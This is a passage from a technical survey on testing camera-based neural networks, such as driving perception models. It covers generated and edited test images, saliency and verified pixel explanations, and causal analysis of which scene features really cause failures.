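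The tool finds all training images that meet the precondition, either by using existing scene descriptions or by asking a vision-language model yes-or-no questions. It uses these images to adapt Flux, a diffusion model that generates images from text. Without this step, Flux changed the camera height and put oncoming cars in the wrong places. The adapted model generates 1,000 images for each requirement, the network under test processes them, and the tool counts how often the output breaks the postcondition.

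The tests covered 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving. According to automatic classifiers, 91.9% of the images met the requirements' preconditions, and the network failed at least once on 17 of the 19.

One failing requirement was to slow down for a red or yellow light. People who looked at the failing images saw red lights far down the road. It may be better to add a condition such as "within 25 metres" to the requirement than to change the network.

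Another requirement was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres. The researchers looked at 30 of the failures, and every one had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network had been right not to accelerate. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement, measured as a share of all the tests. Since 11.3% of the tests failed, the sample suggests that all the failures were false. After the researchers removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and adapted the generator again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also false.

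RBT4DNN relies on people to explain the failures. They compared images on which an eyeglasses detector failed with images on which it passed, and suspected that the gender of the person pictured mattered. The generated faces differ from one another in many ways, so comparing any two of them can't show whether gender was the reason.

### Changing one feature with an image editor

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, August 2026) edits images instead of generating new ones. It starts with images on which the network meets the requirement and changes a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the car in front. If the edited image still meets the precondition, the network's output must still meet the postcondition.

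An engineer first arranges the features in trees. For the vehicle in front, the tree begins:

VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)

Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)

Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

The word "xor" means that only one of the options can apply, and the underscore leaves room for features nobody has listed. SeFaR then works down the tree:

1. A diffusion model receives an image and an instruction to change one feature and keep everything else. SeFaR makes ten edits of each of 100 images, so there are 1,000 tests per feature.
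2. The network under test processes the edited images, and SeFaR keeps every pair of original and edited image in which the edit broke the postcondition.
3. A vision-language model compares the two images in each pair and describes what changed, using the features below the current one in the tree and, where there is an underscore, its own words.
4. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups them, so that "blue" and "Dark Blue" count as one answer.
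5. The most common answers become the features to edit in the next round.

In the first round of one test, the editor could change the vehicle in front in any way. In the next round, it changed only the vehicle's colour or only its type, and in a later round it made the vehicle a particular colour. The vision-language model introduced "teal", which was not in the original tree, and SeFaR added it as a new branch.

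The table below shows some of the results for two driving requirements. The last column, 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), is the calculated failure rate for the combined edit if the two changes caused failures independently.

| Requirement | Edit | Tests that failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate towards a vehicle within 10 m | Vehicle made green | 39.7% | |
| | Vehicle made blue | 11.3% | |
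| | Vehicle made a truck | 10.5% | |
| | Vehicle made a green truck | 25.5% | 46% |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% | |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% | |
| | Lighting and pole together | 51.3% | 48% |

Lighting and the pole together cause more failures than either alone, but about as many as expected if the two acted independently. A green truck causes fewer failures than a green vehicle in general, which contradicts Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combined changes make the network more vulnerable.

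The figure for green is the most striking. The network learned from simulated driving in which cars accelerate at green lights, so it may associate any green patch ahead with accelerating. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The network had to find big rocks in NASA's photographs of Mars. Adding a dust storm made it fail in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. Only this part of the study starts from unaltered photographs. The original images for the driving tests came from RBT4DNN's generators, which were trained on pictures of a simulated town. The researchers also started from generated images for a NASA rover on Earth, because the rover's own images were too similar to each other.

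### One fault behind several failures

SeFaR's largest failure rates came from changing the whole background:

| Required output | Number of requirements | Failures after changing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate, or slow down | 2 | None |
| Accelerate | 1 | 63.7% |
| Don't steer right | 2 | None |
| Don't steer left | 2 | 90.3% and 85.6% |

A single fault could account for all seven results, which the paper treats as separate. If the network tends to slow down and steer slightly left whenever the background is unfamiliar, it will pass every test that forbids accelerating or steering right, and fail most of the others. The lanes and traffic lights in the requirements would then have little effect on the results. An engineer could check this in minutes by plotting the steering and acceleration values for all the edited images.

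The sizes of those values also matter. RBT4DNN, from which SeFaR takes its driving requirements, sets the threshold at exactly zero, so even the slightest steering to the left counts as a failure. Some of these failures might move the car by only a few centimetres. Nobody has run the edited images in a closed loop, and doing so would not be simple because each is a single frame.

SeFaR's average failure rate of 16.3% excludes combinations of requirement and feature tree in which the first, broadest edit caused no failures. For example, changing the whole background caused no failures for four of the driving requirements. The average would be lower if it included these combinations.

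### Common answers are not always dangerous ones

SeFaR chooses the features for its next round only from pairs in which the edited image failed. It therefore has the same base-rate problem as an error table that leaves out passing runs. A colour that the editor often chooses will be common among the failures even if it is harmless.

Something like this may have happened with blue vehicles. "Blue" was the answer for 69% of the image pairs, but when SeFaR later made the vehicles blue on purpose, only 11.3% of the tests failed, compared with 39.7% for green. The later round corrects the error for every feature it tests, because it counts passing tests too. But a dangerous colour that the editor rarely produces may never be tested in that round. Describing the passing pairs as well in step 3 would fix this, but it would mean asking the vision-language model many more questions.

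### When an edit changes too much

An edit can also break the precondition. If the new car is smaller or further away than the old one, it may no longer be within 10 metres, so accelerating may be allowed. According to automatic checks, 93.4% of all edited images and 91.3% of those in the driving tests still met their preconditions. The true figures may be higher, because the classifiers for the driving images had recognised the precondition in only about 95% of genuine images that met it. Mozumder and colleagues looked at some images that had failed the check and found that they did meet their preconditions.

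In the driving tests, up to 8.7% of images on average may still be invalid. The tests with green vehicles failed far too often for invalid images to explain the failures. But the tests with trucks failed 10.5% of the time, and invalid images could account for much of this if they fail more often than valid ones. All 30 failures sampled for RBT4DNN's green-light requirement were invalid, which shows that this can happen.

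The checks cover only the precondition, so other unintended changes are harder to catch. An editor that repaints a car green may also remove its brake lights or sharpen the whole picture. SeFaR queries the vision-language model about the intended change, so the answer may be "green" even if the missing brake lights changed the result. The editor may also make a simulated street look like a photograph, which alone could cause a network trained on simulated streets to fail. This might explain why a new background hurt performance so much more than changes to most of the individual features within it.

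A simple control would be to have the editor reproduce each image unchanged, or change something trivial such as a distant cloud, and count the failures. Mozumder and colleagues report no such control. If 5% of the control images failed, an engineer would know to ignore the failures in dust storms and take those with green cars seriously.

### Other tools that edit images

Mozumder and colleagues compare SeFaR with several kinds of recent tool. Benchmarks such as *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) use diffusion models to create disturbed images and measure how well classifiers perform on them, but don't look for the features behind the failures. Methods such as the one in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations via Conceptual Edits* (2025) look for a meaningful change that alters a network's answer. They explain individual images but don't use the result to decide what to edit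 next.

Some tools keep the simulator and use a generative model only to make its images more realistic. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2025) does this with a GAN, and *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models. Engineers still know the simulator settings behind each image, so they can put the failures in an error table and learn rules from them. As Mozumder and colleagues point out, such tools can only vary what the simulator has settings for, whereas an image editor can add a dust storm to any photograph of Mars.

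## Which parts of the image did the wrong output depend on?

An edited image can show that a green car makes a network accelerate, but not whether the network reacted to the roof, the bumper or a reflection on the road. To find out, an engineer can apply an attribution method to a single failing image. The method scores each pixel or region by its influence on one output. The scores usually form a heatmap, or saliency map, with the most influential regions in red. In a closed-loop run, the image to examine is one where the error affected the outcome, such as the last one where a correct detection would have prevented the crash.

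### Hiding parts of the image at random

An image classifier gives each class one probability, so an engineer can hide a region and see how far the predicted class's probability falls. An object detector is harder to test this way because it produces many boxes, each with a position and a set of class probabilities. Some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. Hiding part of the image can move boxes, remove them or change their labels.

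Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, deal with this in D-RISE, a method that needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

1. Draw 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 × 16 cells, and each cell is visible with a probability of 0.5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.
2. Hide the masked parts of the image and run the detector on what remains.
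3. Compare every box the detector proposes with the target, which is the detection to be explained. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight.
4. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up. The sum is the heatmap.

The similarity between the target *t* and a proposed box *j* is

s(*t*, *j*) = IoU(*t*, *j*) × cos(*P*ₜ, *P*ⱼ) × *O*ⱼ

IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares their class probabilities, and *O*ⱼ is the objectness of the proposed box. The method multiplies the three so that a low value for any of them makes the similarity low.

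Suppose that a detector reported a cone where the orange car stood (the numbers are invented). With only the car visible, it still proposes a box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.9, so the weight is 0.65. Four masks give:

| Visible parts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Car | 0.65 |
| Real cones | 0.10 |
| Road | 0 |
| All three | 0.75 |

Adding up the weights of the masks in which each part is visible gives the car a score of 1.40, the cones 0.85 and the road 0.75. The road had no effect on the detection, but its score isn't zero because a part with no influence is still visible in about half of the masks and gets about half of the total weight of 1.50. Only the differences between the regions' scores are therefore meaningful.

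On a Tesla V100 graphics processor, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, another common detector. It uses the same 5,000 runs for every detection in the image.

### A target box for an object the detector missed

Many attribution methods start from an output and work backwards through the network. If a detector misses a pedestrian, these methods have no output to start from, although a miss may be the error that matters most.

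An engineer can draw a box around the missed pedestrian, label it "pedestrian" and use that as the target, because D-RISE doesn't require the target to come from the detector. In a simulator, a program can draw the box.

This works because a detector normally proposes many more boxes than it reports, discarding those with low confidence and those that overlap a better one. A weak proposal near the pedestrian therefore still produces a weight above zero, and that weight changes with the masks.

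In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They conclude that the detector had found useful features and probably lost the object in a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. If a map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features. The two cases need different repairs. If the fault is a badly set threshold, adjusting it is faster than retraining the network.

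The weights need checking first. If the best similarity in 5,000 runs is 0.02, the map may be mostly chance variation, and software that rescales the colours for each image will still show some region in red.

When the detector mislabels an object or places its box badly, an engineer can make one map for the reported detection and another for the true one, then subtract one from the other. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a television that the detector had labelled a microwave, and traced the error to the area around the screen. For an umbrella whose box was too large, the maps differed at the handle.

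### When heatmaps mislead

People tend to trust a heatmap that highlights what they expected. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 study that Petsiuk and colleagues cite, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some widely accepted methods hardly changed. Such maps can look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. Someone who already suspects the orange car will find a map that outlines the car persuasive, even if the map doesn't depend on what the network learned.

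Petsiuk and colleagues repeated the test with D-RISE, and random weights made its maps unintelligible. This rules out the worst kind of failure, but the test is easy for D-RISE to pass because any method that computes its scores from the detector's outputs will respond when those outputs become random. A map can depend on the trained weights and still give the wrong region the highest score.

Another common test, the pointing game, measures how often a map's highest-scoring point lies on the object. With D-RISE, it did for 85% of detections, compared with 52% for a gradient-based method and 42% for Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers. However, the test assumes that the detector relies on the object itself. If the detector recognises sinks by the tap above them, a correct map fails. Averaged over many images, D-RISE's maps for sinks had high scores above the box, where the tap usually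 is.

A deletion test avoids this assumption by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how quickly the detection disappears. On this test, D-RISE did only slightly better than the gradient method, scoring 0.0440 against 0.0464 (lower is better).

The best evidence for D-RISE comes from a detector in which Petsiuk and colleagues planted a fault. They trained YOLOv3 on images with a coloured dot on one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant in new images, it could make the detector report a hydrant in the background, and the map for that false detection highlighted the dot. A map averaged over all hydrant detections also showed a bright spot at the corner, so an engineer might have noticed the fault without knowing about the dots. The researchers show a few such cases but don't report how often the map highlighted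 the dot.

The paper also explains the same heatmap in two ways. In one image, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle. The figure's caption attributes the error to the dot, while the main text attributes it to the similarity between the tops of hydrants and bottles. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the output, but people have to infer why.

The mask grid limits how much detail the method can show. In an image 640 pixels wide, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid is 40 pixels across, so a distant cone may fit inside a single cell. A finer grid shows more detail but needs more masks to avoid speckles. A half-hidden street also looks unlike anything in the training set, so some of the change in the output may come from the masking itself rather than from the loss of a particular region.

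### Pixels that are enough to keep the output

Some methods select a part of the image that is supposed to be enough to produce the output, rather than scoring regions. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tested this for the anchor algorithm, which selects whole segments of an image. The test kept the selected segments of 100 traffic signs and replaced the rest with parts of other pictures, 1,000 times per sign. The label stayed the same every time for only 15 of the 100 signs. In one case, the network classified a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

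Their own method, VeriX, asks a network verifier for a proof. For a network *f* and an image *x*, a set of pixels *A* is a verified explanation if

|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

for every image *x*′ that has the same values as *x* in *A* and differs by at most ε in each of the other pixels. For a classifier, the condition is simply that the label stays the same. The explanation is minimal if removing any pixel from *A* would break the guarantee.

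The guarantee covers infinitely many images, but only those with small changes outside *A*. In the tests, ε was 5% of the pixel range for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. The traffic sign value is about one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The anchor explanations had to hold on completely new backgrounds, so the 100% that Wu and colleagues list for VeriX beside the anchor results doesn't refer to the same test.

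If the network estimates a distance, δ can be chosen to suit how the controller uses the estimate. In the orange-car crash, the network estimated 14.5, and the car changed lanes when the estimate was below 15. With δ just under 0.5, a verified explanation would be a set of pixels that is enough to keep the estimate below 15.

The algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and considers them one at a time:

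1. Ask the verifier whether the output can change if this pixel and all those already freed vary by up to ε.
2. If it can't, free the pixel for good.
3. If it can, keep the pixel in the explanation and store the verifier's counterexample.

One pass is enough, because a pixel that the algorithm couldn't free early on can't be freed later, when even more pixels are varying. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel (Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per question), that pixel stays in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

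### The explanation depends on the order

Take an image with three pixels *a*, *b* and *c*, all equal to 1. The output is positive if 2*a* + 2*b* + *c* exceeds 2, and each pixel can vary from 0 to 1. The original total is 5. To see whether a group of pixels can be free, set them all to 0 and check that the total still exceeds 2:

| Order | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
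| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*: total 3, free | *b*: total 1, keep | *c*: total 2, keep | {*b*, *c*} |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *c*: total 4, free | *a*: total 2, keep | *b*: total 2, keep | {*a*, *b*} |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *b*: total 3, free | *a*: total 1, keep | *c*: total 2, keep | {*a*, *c*} |

All three explanations are valid and minimal, and no pixel appears in all of them. An engineer who sees only {*b*, *c*} might conclude that *a* is irrelevant, but *a* has twice the weight of *c* and is missing only because the algorithm tried removing it first.

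VeriX chooses the order by changing each pixel on its own and measuring the effect on the network's confidence. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. For the digits, this gave explanations averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for random orders. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller explanations may be more trustworthy. Preferring smaller explanations is a reasonable way to avoid clutter, but it can't always decide between them, since all three sets in the example have two pixels.

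Finding the smallest possible set usually takes too much computation. Even finding a minimal one takes many verifier queries, while checking a given set takes only one, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out.

### What the set means when the output is wrong

VeriX explains both right and wrong outputs. Suppose the correct answer in the three-pixel example is negative. The explanation {*b*, *c*} then means that changing *a* cannot correct the error as long as *b* and *c* keep their values. These two pixels are not the reason the error arose, and fixing the values of *a* and *b* would preserve it just as well. The reason may be a gap in the training data or a feature that the network confuses with another, neither of which is a set of pixels.

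The stored counterexamples don't show why the output was wrong either. Each shows a change that alters the output, but in a classifier with ten labels the new label may also be wrong. If no change of up to ε anywhere in the image can alter the output, the explanation is an empty set. For a wrong output, this means that the error is stable under such changes, though parts of the image may still have contributed to it.

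Wrong outputs also tend to have much larger explanations. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this with VeriX+, an improved version of the tool. On a small digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones. The larger figure is about half of the image's 784 pixels, too many to show an engineer where to look. Explanations are probably larger for wrong answers because the network is often close to choosing another label, so the verifier can free few pixels.

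The size of an explanation can, however, help detect wrong outputs. In tests with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence told them apart with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs. But the explanations take tens of seconds or longer to compute, which is too slow to warn a moving car.

### Network sizes and run times

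The networks in the first VeriX study were tiny. The main digit classifier had two hidden layers of 10 neurons and about 8,000 weights and biases. A version of TaxiNet had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and took images of 27 × 54 pixels. Wu and colleagues also ran three standard designs on all three kinds of image, with ε at 3%. The table gives the average time for one explanation:

| Network | Digits | TaxiNet | Traffic signs |
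|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 2.7 min | 1.9 min | 11 min |
| Two hidden layers of 30 neurons | 10 min | 6.4 min | 30 min |
| Small convolutional network | 83 min | 147 min | 216 min |

Convolutional layers, which most camera networks use, made the method far slower. For a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 activation units, Wu and colleagues had to use a faster, approximate analysis, and one explanation still took almost two and a half hours. The approximation also makes the explanations larger. In a test on digits, it increased their size from 181 pixels to 331.

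For TaxiNet, the explanations included the centreline, a more distant line, and an area at the bottom of the image where the centreline might have been. Including that area makes sense, because a missing line is also evidence about the plane's position. In all six examples, though, the network's estimate was within 20 centimetres of the truth, so none of them explains a failure.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the guarantee covers modest changes in brightness caused by the weather. But it holds only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values. A cloud darkens the whole image, including the centreline. The afternoon shadow that disturbed the original TaxiNet would be outside the guarantee for the same reason.

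### Freeing pixels in batches

VeriX+ reduces the number of questions by trying to free half of the remaining pixels at once, and splits the group only if that fails. It also uses ε when choosing the order. For a convolutional network that reads traffic signs, Wu and colleagues report that the average explanation shrank from 569 pixels to 356, and the time fell from 32 minutes to about 4.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) remove the need to choose an order in advance. They point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels are important, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Their tool calculates how much each pixel could reduce the margin between the network's answer and each rival answer. It frees a batch of pixels together if their combined reductions can't use up the margin over any rival.

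In the three-pixel example, the margin is the total of 5 minus the threshold of 2, which is 3. Freeing *a* or *b* can reduce the margin by 2, and freeing *c* can reduce it by 1. Any pixel can be free on its own, but no two can be free together, so it would be wrong to test pixels separately and then free all that pass. FAME instead adds up the reductions. It starts with the pixel that has the smallest reduction, so it frees *c*, cannot free another, and returns {*a*, *b*}. This rule for picking pixels replaces the order, but {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} are still equally valid.

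In a real network, the costs are estimates from a linear approximation, which is poor when every pixel can vary. FAME therefore begins by limiting how many pixels may change at once. After it frees a batch, it recalculates the costs and looks for more. A final run of VeriX+ removes any pixels that the approximation kept unnecessarily:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
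| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its explanations were larger for one of the four networks. They also applied it to a residual network that classifies small colour photographs, and believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex design. This is progress, but explaining a detector that processes full camera images is still a long way off.

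### Aiming at the most dangerous confusion

A stop sign may be most easily confused with a "no passing" sign, but misreading it as a 60 km/h limit would be the most dangerous mistake. VeriX rules out a change to any other label, so the most easily confused label often determines the explanation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that lets the user specify the dangerous label.

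The tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of the named label *t*. It then looks for the largest group *A* at the top of this ranking for which

lowest score of *y* > highest score of *t*

when the pixels in *A* vary by up to ε and all others stay fixed. Here *y* is the original label. A binary search needs only about ten verifier queries for a digit image, instead of up to 784.

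The pixels marked by ViTaX have the opposite meaning to those marked by VeriX. VeriX marks pixels that must stay fixed, while ViTaX marks pixels that can change without turning "stop" into "60 km/h". In the three-pixel example, with the order *a*, *b*, *c*, ViTaX would mark *a*, and VeriX would mark *b* and *c*.

This also undermines one of the paper's comparisons. Wang and colleagues count smaller sets as better and report an average of 31 pixels for traffic signs, against 765 for VeriX. But these 31 pixels are the ones that can safely vary, so a smaller set means that the proof covers changes to fewer pixels. Wang and colleagues themselves treat an empty set as a sign of a fragile decision. The difference in speed is easier to interpret, with their method taking 47 seconds and VeriX taking 26 minutes.

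ViTaX also handled digit networks with up to about 694,000 parameters in under 70 seconds. For these, it used CP-Star, a solver from a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the results may not be strict proofs. In a separate test on a small network, the sets CP-Star approved averaged 130.3 pixels, compared with 129.7 for an exact solver. If both solvers ran on the same images with the same ranking, CP-Star must have approved some unsafe sets.

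The guarantee rules out only confusion with the named label, so the output could still change to a third label. The main tests used images that the network had classified correctly, and Wang and colleagues say that studies with domain experts are still needed. For a wrong output, an engineer could set *t* to the correct label. The marked pixels would then be those where small changes cannot restore the correct label, but the paper doesn't try this.

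### Pixels or scenes?

For most decisions about a failing system, a description of the scene is more useful than a list of 399 pixels. An engineer can use the description to search the training data for vans at close range in the rain, simulate more of them, or forbid the system to operate in those conditions. The list can't be used this way because it applies to only one image. When the van moves half a metre, its edges fall on different pixels.

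Pixel explanations are most helpful when the table of scene features omits a relevant feature. In the tests of squeezeDet, for example, the game added pedestrians that the researchers had not requested. A heatmap for each false detection could have shown whether the detector had mistaken one of them for a car, and the researchers could then have added pedestrians to the table. Heatmaps also work on photographs with no scene description, and they can help distinguish an object the network never recognised from one that a later step discarded.

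D-RISE is usually a better choice than a verified explanation for finding which parts of an image a wrong output depended on. It runs on full-sized detectors and takes about two hours to process 100 failing images with YOLOv3. VeriX and its successors are worth the computing time when someone needs a guarantee that small changes in part of an image cannot affect the output of a small network.

An engineer with many failures can use the scene rules to pick images of each type of failure, then make heatmaps for those images and for similar ones that the network got right. If a tap, a dot or a patch of road is bright only in the heatmaps of the failures, the engineer can name it and add it to the semantic feature space.

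## Does a feature found in the failures cause them?

A feature can be much more common in failing scenes than in passing ones without causing the failures, because it may only occur alongside the feature that does cause them. An engineer who retrains the network on scenes with the first feature may not fix the failures.

### How a harmless feature comes to look harmful

Features can be correlated even in a simulator, where the engineer chooses the settings. The Scenic program for TaxiNet sampled rain only with certain cloud types, so any failures caused by rain would also be associated with those cloud types. An active sampler can also introduce correlations between unrelated features, as in the runway-crossing example.

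Simulators also vary things that nobody records. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) points out that the driving simulator CARLA leaves out a pedestrian if another one is standing at the starting point, and doesn't log how many it placed. Two runs with identical settings can therefore contain different numbers of pedestrians.

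In an invented example, a test program starts most of its low-sun runs on a road that leads towards a huge advertising screen, which shines into the camera at all hours:

| Sun | Glare from the screen | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Low | No | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| High | Yes | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| High | No | 450 | 18 | 4% |

Overall, low-sun runs fail about four times as often as high-sun runs (33% versus 8%). But the height of the sun makes no difference among runs with glare, or among runs without it. Glare is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and tends to occur together with the suspected feature. Correcting for base rates doesn't help, because 33% and 8% are already failure rates.

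Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) met a similar problem with real photographs in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. They tested DETR, an object detector, on pictures of people with labelled skin tones, and it detected people with lighter skin more reliably. When they kept only the pictures in which everyone had the same skin tone, it detected people with darker skin more reliably. They attribute the reversal to confounding. The filter also raises the share of pictures that show only one person, since these always pass it, so neither result isolates the effect of skin tone.

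They then used CARLA, with one type of pedestrian per run. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector did worse on children. This evidence is better but still imperfect, because the simulator had so few pedestrian figures that they used only one per skin tone. A difference in clothing could have hidden an effect of skin tone or been mistaken for one.

### Setting a feature instead of observing it

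The causal effect of a feature is the difference in failure rate when an engineer sets it to one value or another and holds everything else fixed. If *s*[*f* = *a*] is scene *s* with feature *f* set to *a*, and fail is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

effect = average over all scenes *s* of ( fail(*s*[*f* = *a*]) − fail(*s*[*f* = *b*]) )

In the example, the effect of a low sun is zero. An engineer could discover this by rewriting the program so that it picks the height of the sun independently of the road. The plain difference in failure rates then estimates the effect, apart from chance. With the runs that already exist, the engineer can compare low and high sun separately for each level of glare, then average the differences. Glare was present in 45% of all runs, so the result is

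0.45 × (40% − 40%) + 0.55 × (4% − 4%) = 0

A test that changes a feature while holding everything else fixed should still let the feature's consequences change. If lowering the sun produced glare, and the glare made the network fail, then the low sun would be a cause of the failure. Holding the glare fixed would hide that effect.

Foster and colleagues decide what to hold fixed by drawing a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. A program can then use the arrows to identify which variables confound a comparison. Its answer is reliable only if the diagram is correct, and leaving out an arrow assumes there is no direct effect.

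### Rendering the same scenes twice

The most direct test is to run each scene twice with only one feature changed. For the orange-car crash, an engineer could take 200 scenes with an orange car behind the cones, repaint the car white and run them all again. The invented results might be:

| | White car: passes | White car: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Orange car: passes | 150 | 8 |
| Orange car: fails | 20 | 22 |

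The failure rate is 21% with orange cars and 15% with white ones, so the effect of orange is 6 percentage points. All the evidence for a difference comes from the 28 scenes in which the outcome changed with the colour. If colour had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time. Of the 42 crashes with an orange car, 22 also happen with a white one, so colour can't be the whole explanation.

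The eight flips in the other direction may mean that white cars are harder to detect in some scenes, for instance against a bright sky. They may also come from variation between simulator runs, which the engineer can measure by rerunning the orange scenes unchanged. For images made by a generative model, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) renders every scene with nine random seeds and looks for errors that persist across them.

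Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran a paired test on Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in four camera views and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. They reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the car's lane. Their figures for the 24 scenes that ran both with and without the vehicle imply this table of front collisions:

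| | Vehicle added: no collision | Vehicle added: collision |
|---|---|---|
| No vehicle added: no collision | 5 | 13 |
| No vehicle added: collision | 0 | 6 |

All 13 flips went the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times. Repeating the unedited scenes produced no comparable shift. The obstacle was avoidable, since stopping required only a gentle deceleration of at most 1.4 metres per second squared.

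An inserted vehicle might look unnatural to the network, so Cercola and colleagues also used vehicles that were already in the recordings. In one run the vehicle ahead drove on, and in the other it stopped. The car hit it in 16 of 38 scenes when it stopped and in none when it drove on.

A paired test can also screen many features at once. Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scene BERT*, made one change to each of 10,000 CARLA scenes, rendered the result and compared a car detector's scores before and after. A language model trained on scene descriptions chose the changes, which kept the scenes realistic. The table shows how often a change to a feature lowered the score, or a change away from it raised the score, by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

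| Feature | Changes tested | Share with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| One model of bicycle | 123 | 24.4% |
| Dark, cloudy weather | 36 | 19.4% |
| Cybertruck (a large pickup) | 94 | 6.4% |
| One model of Mercedes | 206 | 1.0% |

Resnick and colleagues then tested the detector on separate sets of images with each feature. It did very badly on bicycles, as expected, but surprisingly well in dark, cloudy weather. Part of the reason may be that the 19.4% figure comes from only seven changes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 36%.

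One change to a scene can also change the image in several ways. Replacing a car with a bicycle, for example, may reveal another vehicle that the car was hiding, as Resnick and colleagues note. Some settings are misleading. Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that CARLA's cloudiness setting darkens the sky but raises the overall level of light, so a test that varies cloudiness also varies how bright the streets are.

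### When two features fail only together

Here are invented failure rates for a network that copes with a low sun and with a wet road, but not with a low sun reflected in a wet road:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 2% | 2% |
| Low sun | 2% | 60% |

An engineer who starts with a high sun and a dry road and changes one feature at a time will find that neither matters. Starting from a failing scene has the opposite problem. Raising the sun usually prevents the failure and so does drying the road, so whoever tries the sun first may blame it alone. The two features interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The size of the interaction is

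60% − 2% − 2% + 2% = 58 percentage points

TaxiNet had a real interaction of this kind, since heavy cloud made it worse at 8 am and better at 2 pm.

A factorial design finds interactions by testing every combination of values. With two values per feature, two features need four combinations, ten need 1,024 and 20 need more than a million. At 100 scenes per combination and one minute per run, ten features would take 71 days on one machine. Testing the features two at a time takes far fewer runs, because ten features have 45 pairs and each pair needs four combinations, or 180 in total. However, pairwise testing can miss failures that require three features.

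With data from uncontrolled runs, an engineer can estimate an interaction by fitting an equation such as

*Y* = *aX* + *bZ* + *cXZ* + *d*

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* and *Z* are features and *c* measures the interaction. Foster and colleagues tried a similar equation on CARLA's scoring rules, for which the right answer is known. The driving score is a penalty for the infraction, multiplied by the share of the route completed and by one minus the share driven outside the lane. With the product term, the fit recovered the penalty for hitting a vehicle, 0.60, exactly. Without it, the estimate for one driving system was 0.482, and the test wrongly reported a fault in the scoring. This was an easy case, because they gave the fit the correct formula.

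Resnick and colleagues tested pairs of changes on their detector. Making the weather dark and cloudy and then turning a vehicle into a certain motorcycle caused a large drop in 62.5% of 72 cases. The rates for each change alone were 19.4% and 6.5%, so about 25% would be expected if the two acted independently. They aren't sure why the combined rate is so high. The 0.2 cut-off for a large drop may explain some of it, because two changes that each lower the score by 0.15 would exceed it only together, even if they don't interact. They also suspect that scenes become less realistic after a second change.

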